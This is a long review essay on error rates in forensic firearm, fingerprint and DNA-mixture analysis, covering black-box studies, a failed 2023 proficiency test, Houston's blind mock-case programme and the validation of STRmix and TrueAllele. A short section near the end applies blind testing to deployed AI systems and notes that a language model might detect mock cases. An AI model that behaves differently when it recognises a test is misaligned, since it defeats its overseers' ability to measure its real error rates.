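The number of inconclusives changes from row to row, but the false positive rate among all answers hardly does, even though the second Ames study used much harder material. When the marks were difficult, most examiners seem to have noticed and declined to answer. That reflects good judgement, but it also means that a method can have a low false positive rate and still often fail to produce an answer. Examiners knew they were being tested in all of these studies, but examiners at Houston's crime laboratory also answered "inconclusive" to about 40% of the comparisons in test cases disguised as ordinary work.

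The best argument for the examiners is that the matches they declared in these studies were usually right. Declared matches matter most to a jury because a false one can convict an innocent person, while an inconclusive answer gives the prosecution little to use. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 851 of 856 declared matches were correct. In the second Ames study, the figures were 1,076 of 1,096 for bullets and 1,056 of 1,082 for cartridge cases. Both Ames teams also told participants not to use their laboratory's usual second check, which might have caught some of the errors.

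In the study by Guyll and colleagues, about half the comparisons were true matches, and 0.6% of declared matches were wrong. That figure is less reassuring where true matches are rarer. With the same error rates and ten different-gun comparisons for every same-gun one, about 6% of declared matches would be wrong.

Inconclusive answers can also harm innocent defendants. Guyll and colleagues found that examiners gave them for 36% of different-gun comparisons but only 6.5% of same-gun ones. About 18% of the examiners identified every true match and called everything else inconclusive, so an "inconclusive" from them was in effect an exclusion. For the Hi-Point, one of the two pistol models, 145 of the 148 inconclusives came from different-gun comparisons. A juror may well take "inconclusive" to mean that the evidence favours neither side, but in these results it favoured the defendant. Guyll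 and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

### Objections to a single rate

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports a study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Noblis, the contractor that had worked on the FBI's fingerprint research. Forty-nine examiners made 3,156 bullet comparisons, some with damaged bullets. The results varied so much with the gun, ammunition, bullet condition and examiner that Hicklin and colleagues advised against summarising them in overall rates.

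The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) explains why a study's overall rate depends on which guns and examiners it includes. Bullets from a Glock 17, whose polygonal rifling has no sharp-edged grooves, produced far more inconclusives than bullets from conventional barrels, so a study with more Glocks would report a different overall rate even with the same examiners. Examiners differed just as much. Two of the 49 made more than half of the false matches. Most of those who made no errors gave fewer correct answers and more inconclusives than average, so ranking examiners by error rate alone would reward caution even when it made them less useful. Eighteen of the 49 never excluded a bullet fired from another gun of the same make and model, although their laboratories allowed such exclusions.

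False matches were similarly concentrated in the second Ames study. Ten of its 173 examiners made all 20 false matches on bullets, and five of those ten made at least 15 of them. The other 163 examiners made none, so the average of 0.7% doesn't describe them or those five.

The Bullet Black Box Working Group also asks anyone who quotes a rate from the study to say whether its denominator is all the items presented, only those the examiner considered fit to compare, or only definite answers. Most of the group's members were firearm examiners, who had no reason to want a high overall error rate reported, but their argument applies equally to a low one. The group concedes that the study was too small to measure precisely the error rate for any particular gun and ammunition, so a court that follows its advice will reject the overall rate and have nothing more specific to replace it.

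In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and concluded that none could establish the validity of firearm comparison and that examiners' error rates remain unknown.

One objection is that none of the studies drew a representative sample of examiners, and the large ones relied on volunteers. In the first Ames study, 218 of the 284 examiners who enrolled returned answers, and in the second, more than 30% of the expected answers were missing. If weaker or less confident examiners were more likely to quit, the published error rates are too low. Nobody knows whether they were, and Cuellar and colleagues fault the researchers for not using standard statistical methods to deal with the missing answers.

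The choice of guns was no more representative. None of the 28 studies reported using damaged or corroded guns, and the researchers did not work out in advance how many guns they would need. Guns differ even within a model. In the second Ames study, the share of different-gun comparisons that examiners correctly excluded ranged from 26% to 86%, depending on which of 27 Beretta pistols had fired the cartridge cases. Comparisons that share a pistol are therefore not independent. Chumbley and colleagues gave 1.57% as the upper limit on their false positive rate for cartridge cases. When Cuellar and colleagues allowed for the small number of guns, fewer than 40, the range of plausible values reached at least 18%. A study with so few guns can't rule out a rate of 18%, although this doesn't make that rate likely.

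They also object to how inconclusives are scored, because answering "inconclusive" on the hardest items can only lower a study's error rate or leave it unchanged. They recommend a procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical tests. The researcher first counts every uncertain answer as a positive, then every one as a negative, and reports both results. For the cartridge cases in the second Ames study, the false positive rate is 51.4% when inconclusives count as positives and 0.92% when they count as negatives.

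That range is fair, but its top end of 51% is hard to believe because it assumes that examiners forced to choose would have called every inconclusive a match. Of the 1,434 inconclusives, 620 were graded as leaning towards exclusion and only 177 as leaning towards a match. Counting just those 177 as false matches gives a rate of about 7%, which is a rough guess at what the examiners would have done, but more plausible than 51%.

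The critics are right that these studies can't establish the error rate of firearm comparison, but they haven't shown that the rate is high. Three large studies with different guns and organisers all found false matches in about 1% of answers or fewer. Their agreement is some evidence that false matches are rare, but the weaknesses they share make it less convincing. All three relied on volunteers who knew they were being tested, and repeating a study with that bias doesn't remove it.

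### Why examiners failed the 2023 test

A false positive rate of 19% was far outside this range and far above the 1% or less that is usual on the company's firearms tests. AFTE appointed a committee to find out why. AFTE accepted that the false matches were real mistakes by examiners and found no sign that anyone had put the wrong bullets in the kits.

The committee heard from several of the examiners involved. One had taken the company's tests since 1998 without giving a wrong or inconclusive answer, and felt that a proficiency test ought to allow a definite answer. A colleague who knew that examiner's conclusions confirmed them. Another examiner spent 32 hours on the bullets over 45 days and intended to report three inconclusives. Three days before the deadline, the laboratory added a note to its quality manual that its accreditation body regarded inconclusives on proficiency tests as "unexpected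 results". The examiner took this to mean that only definite answers would pass, and reported three matches.

The committee also surveyed participants. Thirteen respondents had wrongly matched the first of the hard bullets, and eight of them said they had not relied on the marks alone. Of those eight, five had assumed that the test must contain a match, two had thought an inconclusive answer was inappropriate, and one had believed it was not allowed. The sample is small, and most of the 61 examiners who made false matches didn't reply. Still, the replies show a danger in counting inconclusives as errors. Examiners who expect to be penalised for admitting doubt may guess, and some guesses will be false matches.

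The bullets were poorly marked. Committee members tested ten kits with an instrument that scores how similar two surfaces are, and the three bullets from the suspect's pistol generally got low scores even against one another. One member bought two kits and judged that the bullets in the first could support definite answers but those in the second could not. If so, many of the 407 inconclusives were probably sound, and the 68% figure wrongly counts those answers as errors. Poor marks are a weaker excuse for the 161 false matches, because an examiner who can't see enough detail can answer "inconclusive".

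AFTE also warned against treating the result as an error rate for the whole profession. Among the 195 participants in the United States, 9.2% made at least one false match, compared with 51.2% of the 84 from other countries. The warning is fair, and the 19% should not be quoted against an American examiner as a national average. But the American result is also poor. In the second Ames study, about 6% of examiners made a false match on bullets, with an average of 16 different-gun comparisons each. In the 2023 test, 9% of the Americans made a false match even though each had only three different-gun comparisons, all of them hard.

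Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, welcomed the investigation but argued that it blamed individual examiners for problems across the whole discipline. For instance, examiners can be led to expect a match in casework as well as in tests. Police sometimes submit evidence with a request to match particular bullets to a particular gun. A national database that searches for similar marks sends examiners "leads" with a note that an examiner must confirm them. In casework, as in tests, it is also common for a second examiner to check a conclusion already knowing the first examiner's answer. In a European study of real cases, the odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher when they did not know the first examiner's conclusion.

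They also found AFTE inconsistent about what makes an answer correct. The committee argued against scoring people by the majority answer, because a skilled examiner who correctly excluded a bullet could be marked wrong if most others had said "inconclusive". Scurich and Albright replied that if the truth is the standard, every inconclusive in the 2023 test was an error, since none of the bullets came from the suspect's gun. That follows only if every answer must be either right or wrong. Guyll and colleagues also score answers against the truth, but count inconclusives as neither right nor wrong. Their approach seems better to me, provided that the researcher publishes the numbers of right, wrong and inconclusive answers, because it distinguishes doubt from error.

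Scurich and Albright would rather have examiners rate their confidence in every answer, which would show how well each examiner can tell matches from non-matches without forcing them to guess.

Their own use of the test has a weakness. They argue that the kits varied too much for the answers to be pooled sensibly, and that nobody has shown the bullets to be as hard to compare as those in casework. Both points count against treating 19% as a measured error rate, yet they conclude that the figure undermines the profession's claims of high accuracy. It can do so only in a limited way, because one bad result is enough to show that trained examiners don't always recognise when marks are too poor to support a match, but not how often this happens in real cases.

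The company that ran the test employed none of the examiners, knew the true answers, and published the counts needed to calculate these rates. But it was not disinterested, because the laboratories it tests are its customers. They need regular proficiency testing to keep their accreditation, and they have little reason to buy a test that their staff might fail. The company's president, who said that the community favours easy tests, also acknowledged "commercial pressure to make proficiency tests easier", according to a 2016 federal document that Scurich and Albright cite. The company states that its results do not establish error rates for the profession, but examiners' scores on its tests regularly appear in court as evidence of their skill.

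According to Collaborative Testing Services' *AFTE PTRC Report Statement* (2024), the company often heard from customers that proficiency tests were not challenging enough, and it designed test 23-5262 in response. It admitted that the test was harder than intended and promised stricter quality control.

The company had received a warning before the kits went out. Three laboratories tried the test in advance, and eight of their nine answers on the hard bullets were inconclusive. One of the laboratories called it the most difficult proficiency test it had ever received. The company was not concerned. Some laboratories forbid exclusions between guns with the same class characteristics, so the company accepted both inconclusives and exclusions as correct, and all three laboratories passed.

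## Blind testing at the Houston crime laboratory

Everyone who took the 2023 firearms test knew it was a test, and several examiners picked their answers partly by guessing what the testers expected. They couldn't have done that with a case they believed to be real. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has given its staff mock cases that look real. Employees invent crimes, manufacture the evidence and slip it in among the genuine submissions.

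Many people in the field doubted that blind testing could work. The researchers behind the FBI's fingerprint study thought blind tests using physical evidence across many laboratories would be "complex to the point of infeasibility", according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article that draws on interviews with Houston's managers. Houston had a reason to try because its laboratory opened in 2014 after what *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls "a notorious public failure of justice" in the city's forensic work. The laboratory is a local government corporation with its own board, so it doesn't answer to the police, although they send it most of its evidence.

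### How a mock case gets through the laboratory

Blind tests start in the Quality Division, which is separate from the sections that examine evidence and reports directly to senior management. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), staff take a suspect's name from a fake-name website and a Houston address from an online map, and choose an offence that fits the evidence. They draw a case number from the police records system close to the supposed date of the crime, because the numbers run in sequence and one out of order would stand out.

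Several police officers let the laboratory submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer about the mock case so that the officer doesn't reveal it if an examiner calls with a question. The evidence goes to the police property room, gets a barcode and comes back by the normal route. Case managers handle most contact with investigators, which also keeps examiners on real cases from hearing things about the suspect that might sway them.

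For firearms cases, the section's managers fire guns that the police were going to destroy, guns that staff own, or guns from the laboratory's reference collection. When a case involves more than one gun, they mark the bullets and cartridge cases with an ultraviolet pen. The examiner can't see the ink, but the managers can later use it to tell which gun fired each item, whatever numbers the examiner has given them. Bullets fired into a water tank come out cleaner than bullets that have hit a wall or a person, so the managers have tried other targets, including a cow's liver on one occasion.

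The laboratory aims for mock cases to make up about 5% of each section's work. In 2018 that meant 30 drug cases a month, 14 toxicology cases and one firearms case.

A mock case tests every step between the property room and the final report. In one mock case, an officer had ticked a box requesting fingerprint work on a drug package, but the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked it. An open test that arrives by post with instructions for one examiner would not have exposed that mistake. The laboratory added a third check.

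Examiners know that the programme exists, but not which cases are mock ones. An examiner who reports a suspected mock case wins a $10 gift card if right and owes the director $1 if wrong, so a report makes money on average if its chance of being right is better than 1 in 11. Only about 1 in 20 cases is a mock, so reporting cases at random would lose money, but a fairly mild suspicion is worth reporting. The laboratory wants these reports so that it can learn what to fix.

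By the end of 2018 analysts had completed 861 mock cases and recognised 51 of them, about 6%. (Hundl and colleagues give a total of 901, but 40 of those were second checks that the examiners knew about.) They recognised 31 of 284 drug cases and 3 of 25 firearms cases, but only 1 of 107 fingerprint comparisons. Neat handwriting on the forms was one clue, so the Quality Division's staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. A fingerprint analyst noticed that nobody would hold a crowbar the way the prints suggested. One examiner said a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly identified the case as a mock one, although she had never examined that gun.

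The true number may be higher, because examiners can suspect a test without reporting it. *Peer-review Blinded Assay Test (P-BAT)*, a proposal for checking cannabis laboratories, also notes that it can be hard to tell when blinding has failed.

### No false matches, and few chances to make one

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 mock cases that 11 examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners made no false matches or false exclusions.

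| Pairs compared | Correct definite answers | Inconclusives | Wrong definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 83 | 109 | 0 |
| Bullets, different guns | 13 | 59 | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 184 | 10 | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 24 | 47 | 0 |

Neuman and colleagues reported that 225 of 558 decisions (40.3%) were inconclusive. The 558 include 29 items, mostly fragments, that examiners correctly judged unfit to compare. Of the remaining 529 comparisons, 42.5% were inconclusive. The laboratory had deliberately made many of the cases hard, for instance by using pairs of guns with the same class characteristics, so neither figure is an estimate of how often its examiners are unsure in real work.

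The bullets were especially hard to compare. All 13 exclusions rested on class characteristics, such as the number of grooves. Examiners never used the fine individual marks to rule out a bullet from a second gun of the same class, and they avoided errors on those pairs by declining to answer.

With no false matches in 143 different-gun pairs, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the false positive rate at 3/143, or about 2%. But 106 of the 143 answers were inconclusive, and counting only the 37 definite answers raises the limit to 3/37, or about 8% (1 in 12). The higher figure is the one to compare with PCAST's limit of 1 in 46 for the first Ames study, because PCAST also counted only definite answers. The Houston test was blind, but it was far too small to rule out an error rate several times higher than the rates from open studies.

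Even 8% is too low a limit, because the comparisons weren't independent. A case with four cartridge cases from each of two pistols allows 16 different-gun comparisons, all between those two pistols. The work was also unevenly spread among examiners. One examiner had primary responsibility for 53 of the 143 different-gun pairs, two had 87 between them, and two others had none.

Treating each case as one trial is more cautious. The two examiners without any different-gun pairs handled five cases, so at most 46 of the 51 cases could have produced a false match. The limit is then 3/46, or 6.5%, compared with 2% when all 143 pairs are counted. This still doesn't account for the inconclusives or for the same few people working on many of the cases.

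Each answer was also the joint conclusion of two examiners, and the second could normally see the first one's conclusion. The results therefore describe the laboratory's reports, which are what a court receives, better than they describe any one examiner's work. In a separate set of 40 firearms checks, the laboratory hid the first conclusion from the second examiner, and the two initially disagreed in eight. In the ordinary mock cases from 2018 to mid-2021, Neuman and colleagues found only one documented disagreement over a conclusion. The comparison is rough because the cases differed, but blind checkers also disagreed more often in the European study.

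The programme is also less independent than its organisation chart suggests. The firearms section's management made the evidence, predicted the results and decided afterwards whether each inconclusive result was reasonable. In 12 bullet comparisons, the ultraviolet ink had rubbed off or nobody had applied it. The section's manager compared those bullets, also couldn't reach a conclusion, and took this as support for the examiners. The laboratory's director, Peter Stout, co-wrote the paper. None of this is likely to have hidden a false match, because the ink would have exposed it. It matters more for the claim that all the results were satisfactory, because that claim depends on the section's own judgement of which inconclusive results were reasonable.

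### Fingerprints: the examiner and the search program

The fingerprint tests also involve software. An examiner enters a latent print into an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which searches a database and returns a list of similar prints. The examiner then decides whether any of them matches. To set up a test, the laboratory adds volunteers' prints to the local database under false names.

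*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 latent prints from 144 mock cases over about two and a half years. Examiners made no false positives, but they did make other kinds of error. The figure of 376 can't be used directly as the sample size in the rule of three, because it is the number of prints submitted, not the number of times an examiner could have picked the wrong person.

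About 92% of the prints were good enough to search, but when the true source was in the database, the search program put that person on the list in only 41.7% of searches. The examiner could not find a match that was not on the list, so the program and examiner together could find the right person in at most about 42% of these searches, and in fewer if the examiner failed to recognise some of the listed matches.

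The laboratory's scoring didn't reveal this weakness. Hundl and colleagues explain that when a search led to no match, a manager checked the program's list, and if the volunteer wasn't on it, the case counted as satisfactory. That is fair to the examiner, who can't choose someone who isn't on the list, but the detective gets no name whether the program or the examiner missed the match. Hundl and colleagues could therefore report that staff had completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, which is a much weaker claim than saying that all 901 answers were correct.

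Gardner and colleagues also scored each print with software that measures image quality and found that the scores tracked the examiners' accuracy. A laboratory could run the same software on its real prints to check whether its mock prints are about as difficult.

### What happened when examiners recognised a test

In 2025 Nicholas Scurich, who had criticised the 2023 test, worked with Stout and others to compare the mock firearms cases that examiners had recognised with those they hadn't. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested.

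If that holds generally, open studies may understate the false positive rate in casework. Suppose an examiner in an open study compares 100 pairs from different guns, calls 50 inconclusive and makes one false match. In casework, the same examiner might call only 35 inconclusive and give definite answers on the other 15, which are probably among the hardest. If one in five of those answers were a false match, the total would rise from one to four. The one-in-five rate is invented for this example, and nobody has measured the real one.

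Scurich called the result "direct proof" that examiners behave differently in tests. Itiel Dror, who had run the Mayfield fingerprint experiment, went further and wrote that the Houston data refuted the entire approach researchers have taken to black-box studies so far.

That is more than the data can support, because they come from one laboratory with 11 examiners, of whom three recognised tests. Stout estimates that there are about 900 firearms examiners in the country. Nobody chose at random which cases examiners would recognise as tests, so the recognised cases may also have differed in other ways. Some looked too clean, which should have made them easier to decide and so can't explain the extra inconclusive results. But an examiner who struggles with a strange item may look at it for longer and become suspicious, in which case the difficulty would have caused both the inconclusive result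 and the recognition. A better experiment would give all the examiners the same items and tell a randomly chosen half of the examiners that they were being tested.

Comparisons between studies don't settle whether examiners call more comparisons inconclusive when they know they are being tested. Scurich and his co-authors pointed out that examiners in a survey estimated that about 20% of their casework was inconclusive, while the rate in some open studies topped 50%. But in Houston, where most of the tests stayed hidden, examiners called 74% of different-gun pairs inconclusive, more than in any of the three large open studies. The choice of guns and a laboratory's practices can evidently matter as much as blinding. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist whose testimony the paper quoted, similarly told Undark that setting one laboratory's tests against national studies "is comparing apples to oranges".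 Max Guyll, who led one of those open studies, also thought the data had too many problems for firm conclusions.

The journal that published the paper opened an investigation after people raised concerns about it, which was still under way in March 2026. The journal doesn't appear to have announced a result since. For now, the paper gives good reason to run the randomised experiment, but it is a poor basis for correcting published error rates.

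### Blind samples in drug-testing and medical laboratories

Medical laboratories provide firmer evidence that open tests overstate accuracy. In a study by the Centers for Disease Control, most laboratories got perfect scores on open tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the samples were disguised as ordinary work. They had given the open samples to their most experienced staff, run them repeatedly, or sent them to another laboratory. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes a similar habit in chemical testing, where some laboratories analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they usually analyse a real sample only once.

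Hospital staff also change their behaviour when someone is watching. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that compliance with hand-cleaning rules was 24 percentage points higher when observers were open than when equally trained observers were hidden. That gap probably doesn't carry over to bullet examination, because anyone can clean their hands if they make the effort, but an examiner can't recover missing marks from a damaged bullet by trying harder.

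The laboratories in the CDC study didn't know that blind samples were coming, but Houston's examiners know that any case might be a test. A permanent programme is hard to keep secret, and the possibility of a test may make staff more careful with every case. If so, a laboratory that doesn't test itself continually may perform worse than Houston's.

US military drug-testing laboratories have used blind samples since the 1980s, but they treat the results as internal quality control and have never published them in scientific journals. The testing has therefore given outsiders no error rate to use.

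### What stands in the way

Staff time costs more than supplies. Five people in Houston's Quality Division share the work, and Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Toxicology had the highest supply costs in 2018, at about $29,000, mostly for blood with a known alcohol content. The firearms section spent nothing on supplies for its mock cases, but about $2,200 on open tests from outside companies.

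Keeping mock cases realistic takes constant attention. When the Dutch national police ran a trial with 21 mock firearms cases among 779 real ones, examiners spotted three because each request contained cartridge cases from more than one gun, which real requests there rarely did. An outside company would struggle to keep up with these local details. The people best placed to disguise a test therefore work for the organisation being tested, which is a problem for anyone who wants an independent result.

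Mock evidence also has to stay out of real criminal databases, where it could link an invented crime to a real person or gun. Houston limits its fingerprint tests to burglaries and other non-violent crimes, because examiners search those prints only in the local database and not in the state and federal databases, which hold the staff's own prints. DNA tests stop before the national database search. For firearms, the laboratory packages cartridge cases as though the police had already scanned them into the national ballistics database. The expected result of a test can also be wrong. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have held only cocaine, and the analyst was right, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample.

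Blind testing is hardest for small laboratories. Many have no separate quality staff, and where there are only two or three examiners, they soon know each other's cases. Small laboratories also can't collect enough results. Lowering the upper limit on a false positive rate to 1% requires about 300 independent different-gun cases without an error, which would take 25 years at Houston's testing rate of one firearms case a month. Laboratories could pool their results, and Houston's staff have proposed sharing test materials, but even bullets from the same gun never carry exactly the same marks. Scurich and Albright mention plastic casts that reproduce a cartridge case almost perfectly. These would solve that problem in an open study, but in a blind one any examiner would notice that the evidence was plastic.

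### Known cases in live work with AI

Houston's fingerprint tests show how a deployer could test people and software together. The laboratory has also considered using mock cases to test whether 3D imaging changes its firearms examiners' conclusions. A police force that uses face recognition could similarly submit photographs of volunteers as if they came from real investigations. Some volunteers should be in the database and some should not, because searching for someone who isn't there is the best test of whether the software and the officer will identify an innocent person.

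The force would need to record what the software offered, what the officer chose and what the final report said. If it kept only the final report, it couldn't tell whether to replace the software or retrain the officers. Testing only the software would miss officers who accept whatever comes first on the list. The force shouldn't copy Houston's rule that a missed candidate counts as satisfactory, because it chose the software and is responsible for what the software misses.

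It is easier to run many blind tests on an AI system. At Houston's rate of 5%, a system that handles 2,000 cases a month would receive 100 mock cases. If all of them were true non-matches, three months without a false positive would lower the upper limit on the false positive rate to about 1%. But the cases would have to differ from one another, and the count would have to restart after each software update. The mix of mock cases is also artificial, so the deployer would have to combine the error rates with its own base rate to work out what share of real alerts are wrong. If the system is a language model, the mock cases may have to be disguised well enough that neither the staff nor the model can detect them.

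The deployer of an AI system also has to stop each mock case before it does harm. A false lead in a crime laboratory can stay in a report until the Quality Division withdraws it, but a live alert may send a nurse away from a patient or a police officer to a volunteer's door. Because the deployer has to step in before that happens, the test will not show whether the nurse or the officer would have caught the mistake on arrival.

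## DNA mixture software: validation by its developers

Houston's fingerprint search program only suggests candidates, and an examiner then compares the prints by eye. With mixed DNA, the software makes the comparison itself. It reports a number for how strongly the sample points to a suspect, and no analyst can check that number by looking. Laboratories therefore depend on whoever has tested the program. At first, the developers of STRmix and TrueAllele, the two most widely used programs, did most of the testing themselves. TrueAllele belongs to a company, Cybergenetics. STRmix was developed by scientists at forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia, which also use it on real cases.

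### Why mixed DNA needs software

A forensic DNA profile records the lengths of short repeated stretches of DNA at a fixed set of places, or loci. At each locus a person has two versions, or alleles, one from each parent, and a machine plots them as peaks on a chart. A chart of one person's DNA is easy to read because it has only one or two peaks per locus.

When several people have touched the same gun or steering wheel, the peaks from their DNA appear on one chart. Two people may share an allele, so a single peak can come from both. The copying process that makes tiny samples readable also adds small false peaks beside real ones, and it can miss an allele completely, which analysts call dropout. Often nobody can tell how many people contributed.

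Analysts used to interpret DNA mixtures largely by judgement, and they disagreed. PCAST described an experiment in which Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts a mixture from a Georgia rape case without any background information. The two original analysts, who had that information, had said that the suspect could not be excluded. Only one of the 17 agreed, and 12 excluded him. In Texas in 2015, laboratories changed how they calculated a common statistic and then recalculated old results. In one case, the estimated chance of a coincidental match rose from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36.

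### What a likelihood ratio measures

The programs report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unknown person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Suppose two people left a stain, and one locus shows four alleles, A, B, C and D, each making up 10% of the alleles in the population. The suspect has A and B. If he contributed, the other person must have C and D, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If two unknown people contributed, they must have all four alleles between them, which can happen in 24 ways, so the probability is 24 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0024. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.0024, or about 8. If the stain had come from one person and shown only A and B, the ratio would have been 50, so mixing has made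 the evidence much weaker.

The programs multiply the ratios from separate loci, so ten loci like this one would give a combined ratio of about 1.6 billion. STRmix and TrueAllele also account for peak heights and the chances of dropout and false peaks. They have to estimate those chances, so the result depends on their assumptions.

The chance that the suspect contributed depends on how many other people could have, so the likelihood ratio alone does not give it. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 and any of 10,000 people might have left the DNA, with nothing else to tell them apart. PCAST's formula for the share of positives that are right, with the likelihood ratio in place of B, puts the chance at 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,999), or about 9%. Yet New York City's laboratory described any ratio above 1,000 as "very strong" support, according to Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues in *The Right To Confront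 Your Accusers* (2019).

### Testing a number that has no correct value

A likelihood ratio of 500 can't be right or wrong in the way that a declared match between a bullet and a gun can. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by NIST, the federal measurement agency, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) explain that no sample has a single true ratio, because the result depends on the laboratory's methods, the program's model and the explanations it compares. A program can even give an innocent person a ratio of 5 without having failed, because some strangers share many alleles by chance.

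Researchers can still test the programs on mixtures made from known people's DNA. They compare each mixture with its contributors and with people who did not contribute. A likelihood ratio is misleading if it is below 1 for a contributor or above 1 for a non-contributor. Counting these results gives something close to a false negative rate and a false positive rate, although both change if a laboratory reports only ratios above a higher cutoff.

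Such a count treats a misleading ratio of 2 the same as a misleading ratio of 2 million. A stricter test is whether the ratios are calibrated. If they are, ratios of about 100 should turn up 100 times as often among contributors as among non-contributors, so at most 1 non-contributor in 100 should get a ratio of 100 or more. If 1,000 non-contributors produced 50 such ratios, when there should be no more than about 10, the program would be overstating the evidence.

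Calibration is hard to check for the huge likelihood ratios that juries often hear. In a passage that Butler and colleagues quote, STRmix co-developer John Buckleton and his colleagues acknowledge that checking a ratio of a billion takes more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors, or a statistical shortcut. The largest ratios therefore depend more on the model than on counted test results.

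Two well-calibrated programs can also disagree about one sample, just as two good weather forecasters can disagree about tomorrow. Cybergenetics argues this about a federal drug case in which TrueAllele gave a ratio of about a millionth and STRmix about a tenth. Both results were evidence against the defendant having contributed DNA, but TrueAllele's was far stronger. The company says that both programs were right and that STRmix used only about 10% of the data. That is possible in principle, but only calibration tests on similar samples could show whether TrueAllele's stronger result was justified.

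### Developers' studies and later ones

In 2016 PCAST found that developers had done most of the studies evaluating DNA mixture software, and it knew of no independent study comparing the programs. It considered STRmix and TrueAllele reliable for mixtures of up to three people, provided that in a three-person mixture each person contributed at least 20% of the DNA and there was enough DNA overall. There was little published evidence outside those limits. In the papers on four-person mixtures, TrueAllele had been tested on 7 and 17 mixtures, and STRmix on 2 and 3.

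Cybergenetics replied that TrueAllele already had extensive validation, including seven peer-reviewed papers, and that a limit on the number of contributors was arbitrary. According to PCAST, the company's founder, Mark Perlin, told the council that testing was unnecessary because the method could not, mathematically, implicate the wrong person. Buckleton, his competitor, agreed with PCAST that testing was needed. PCAST's reason was that a program's assumptions about DNA can be wrong even when the mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound.

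PCAST reported that the two programs had recently given conflicting results in a murder case in upstate New York, differing on whether about 1% of the DNA in a sample came from the defendant, Nick Hillary. The judge excluded the DNA evidence, and Hillary was later acquitted. Cybergenetics, which competes with STRmix, denies that the programs conflicted. It says that STRmix itself excluded Hillary at most settings for the smallest peak to count, and included him only at one setting and with selected data. If that is correct, a study of the program alone would not have been enough, because the analyst's choices could reverse the result.

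NIST scientists then ran the kind of independent comparison that PCAST had found missing. Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, tested STRmix and an open-source program, EuroForMix, on 428 two- to four-person mixtures from a university's public collection. They made 1,257 comparisons with contributors and the same number with non-contributors. Both programs separated the two groups well when there was plenty of good-quality DNA and few contributors. With less DNA or more people, the likelihood ratios moved towards 1 and the groups became harder to tell apart. In two comparisons on two-person mixtures, STRmix gave a true contributor a ratio of zero.

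The test was easier than casework in one respect, because Riman and colleagues told the programs how many people were in each mixture. The non-contributors were also picked at random from a population sample, whereas a real suspect may be a contributor's brother. When Signature Science (2025) validated STRmix for its own laboratory, it found that relatives in a mixture sometimes inflated the ratio.

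Butler and colleagues describe two further studies from 2024. In one, NIST, the FBI and the New Zealand institute where Buckleton worked ran STRmix on the same 265 DNA profiles. More than 92% of the likelihood ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. This is good evidence that the program gives consistent results, but any fault in its model would affect all three laboratories.

The other study compared STRmix with TrueAllele on 48 mixtures. Its lead author, Susan Greenspoon, had previously published a validation of TrueAllele. The two programs' likelihood ratios agreed to within a factor of 100 in 79 of 152 comparisons, but differed by a factor of at least 10,000 in 40. For one four-person mixture with a degraded contributor, TrueAllele gave a ratio of less than one ten-millionth and STRmix gave more than a million. Greenspoon and her co-authors judged that 14 of the differences, or 9% of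 the comparisons, were large enough to affect a conclusion, partly because they treated ratios between a thousandth and a thousand as uninformative.

Results vary even more when laboratories make their own choices. On a proficiency test with a four-person mixture, participants estimated that it contained DNA from three, four or five people, and their ratios ranged from about 100 to 10²⁸. Seven results wrongly excluded a contributor.

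### What NIST could not assess

NIST published a draft of its review in June 2021 and the final version in December 2024. Butler and colleagues looked at 72 published papers on the software and 20 summaries of laboratories' internal validation studies. They concluded that the public data lacked the detail needed for an "external and independent assessment" of how reliable the methods are. Many sources did not give the individual ratios, the contributors' profiles or the settings.

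Crime laboratories must validate a program before using it, but accreditation rules have not required them to publish the data. Auditors check whether a laboratory has done each required type of study, not how reliable the method turned out to be.

NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft. Several laboratories invited its team to inspect their validation data privately. The team declined because the public would then have to trust NIST's reviewers instead of the laboratory, and it believed anyone should be able to check the evidence. That is a good rule for science that can send people to prison. But following it meant that NIST did not read evidence that might have supported the laboratories, so its finding that public data are missing doesn't show that the software is unreliable. Butler and colleagues call this type of software the best available tool for interpreting mixtures.

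The comments changed the review's aim. NIST had set out to assess the reliability of mixture interpretation in general, but it concluded in the final version that this isn't feasible for likelihood ratios, even with better data, because there is no true ratio to compare them with. A court instead needs test results from known samples about as complex as the one in the case.

*Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022), which Buckleton co-authored, examined the figures in NIST's draft review on errors in commercial proficiency tests. The final review says that participants generally do very well on these tests, but that most of the samples are easy, with two contributors and plenty of DNA. NIST has no program to sell, but it was not entirely new to the debate, because John Butler, the review's lead author, had advised PCAST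 in 2016 and agreed with its finding on mixtures.

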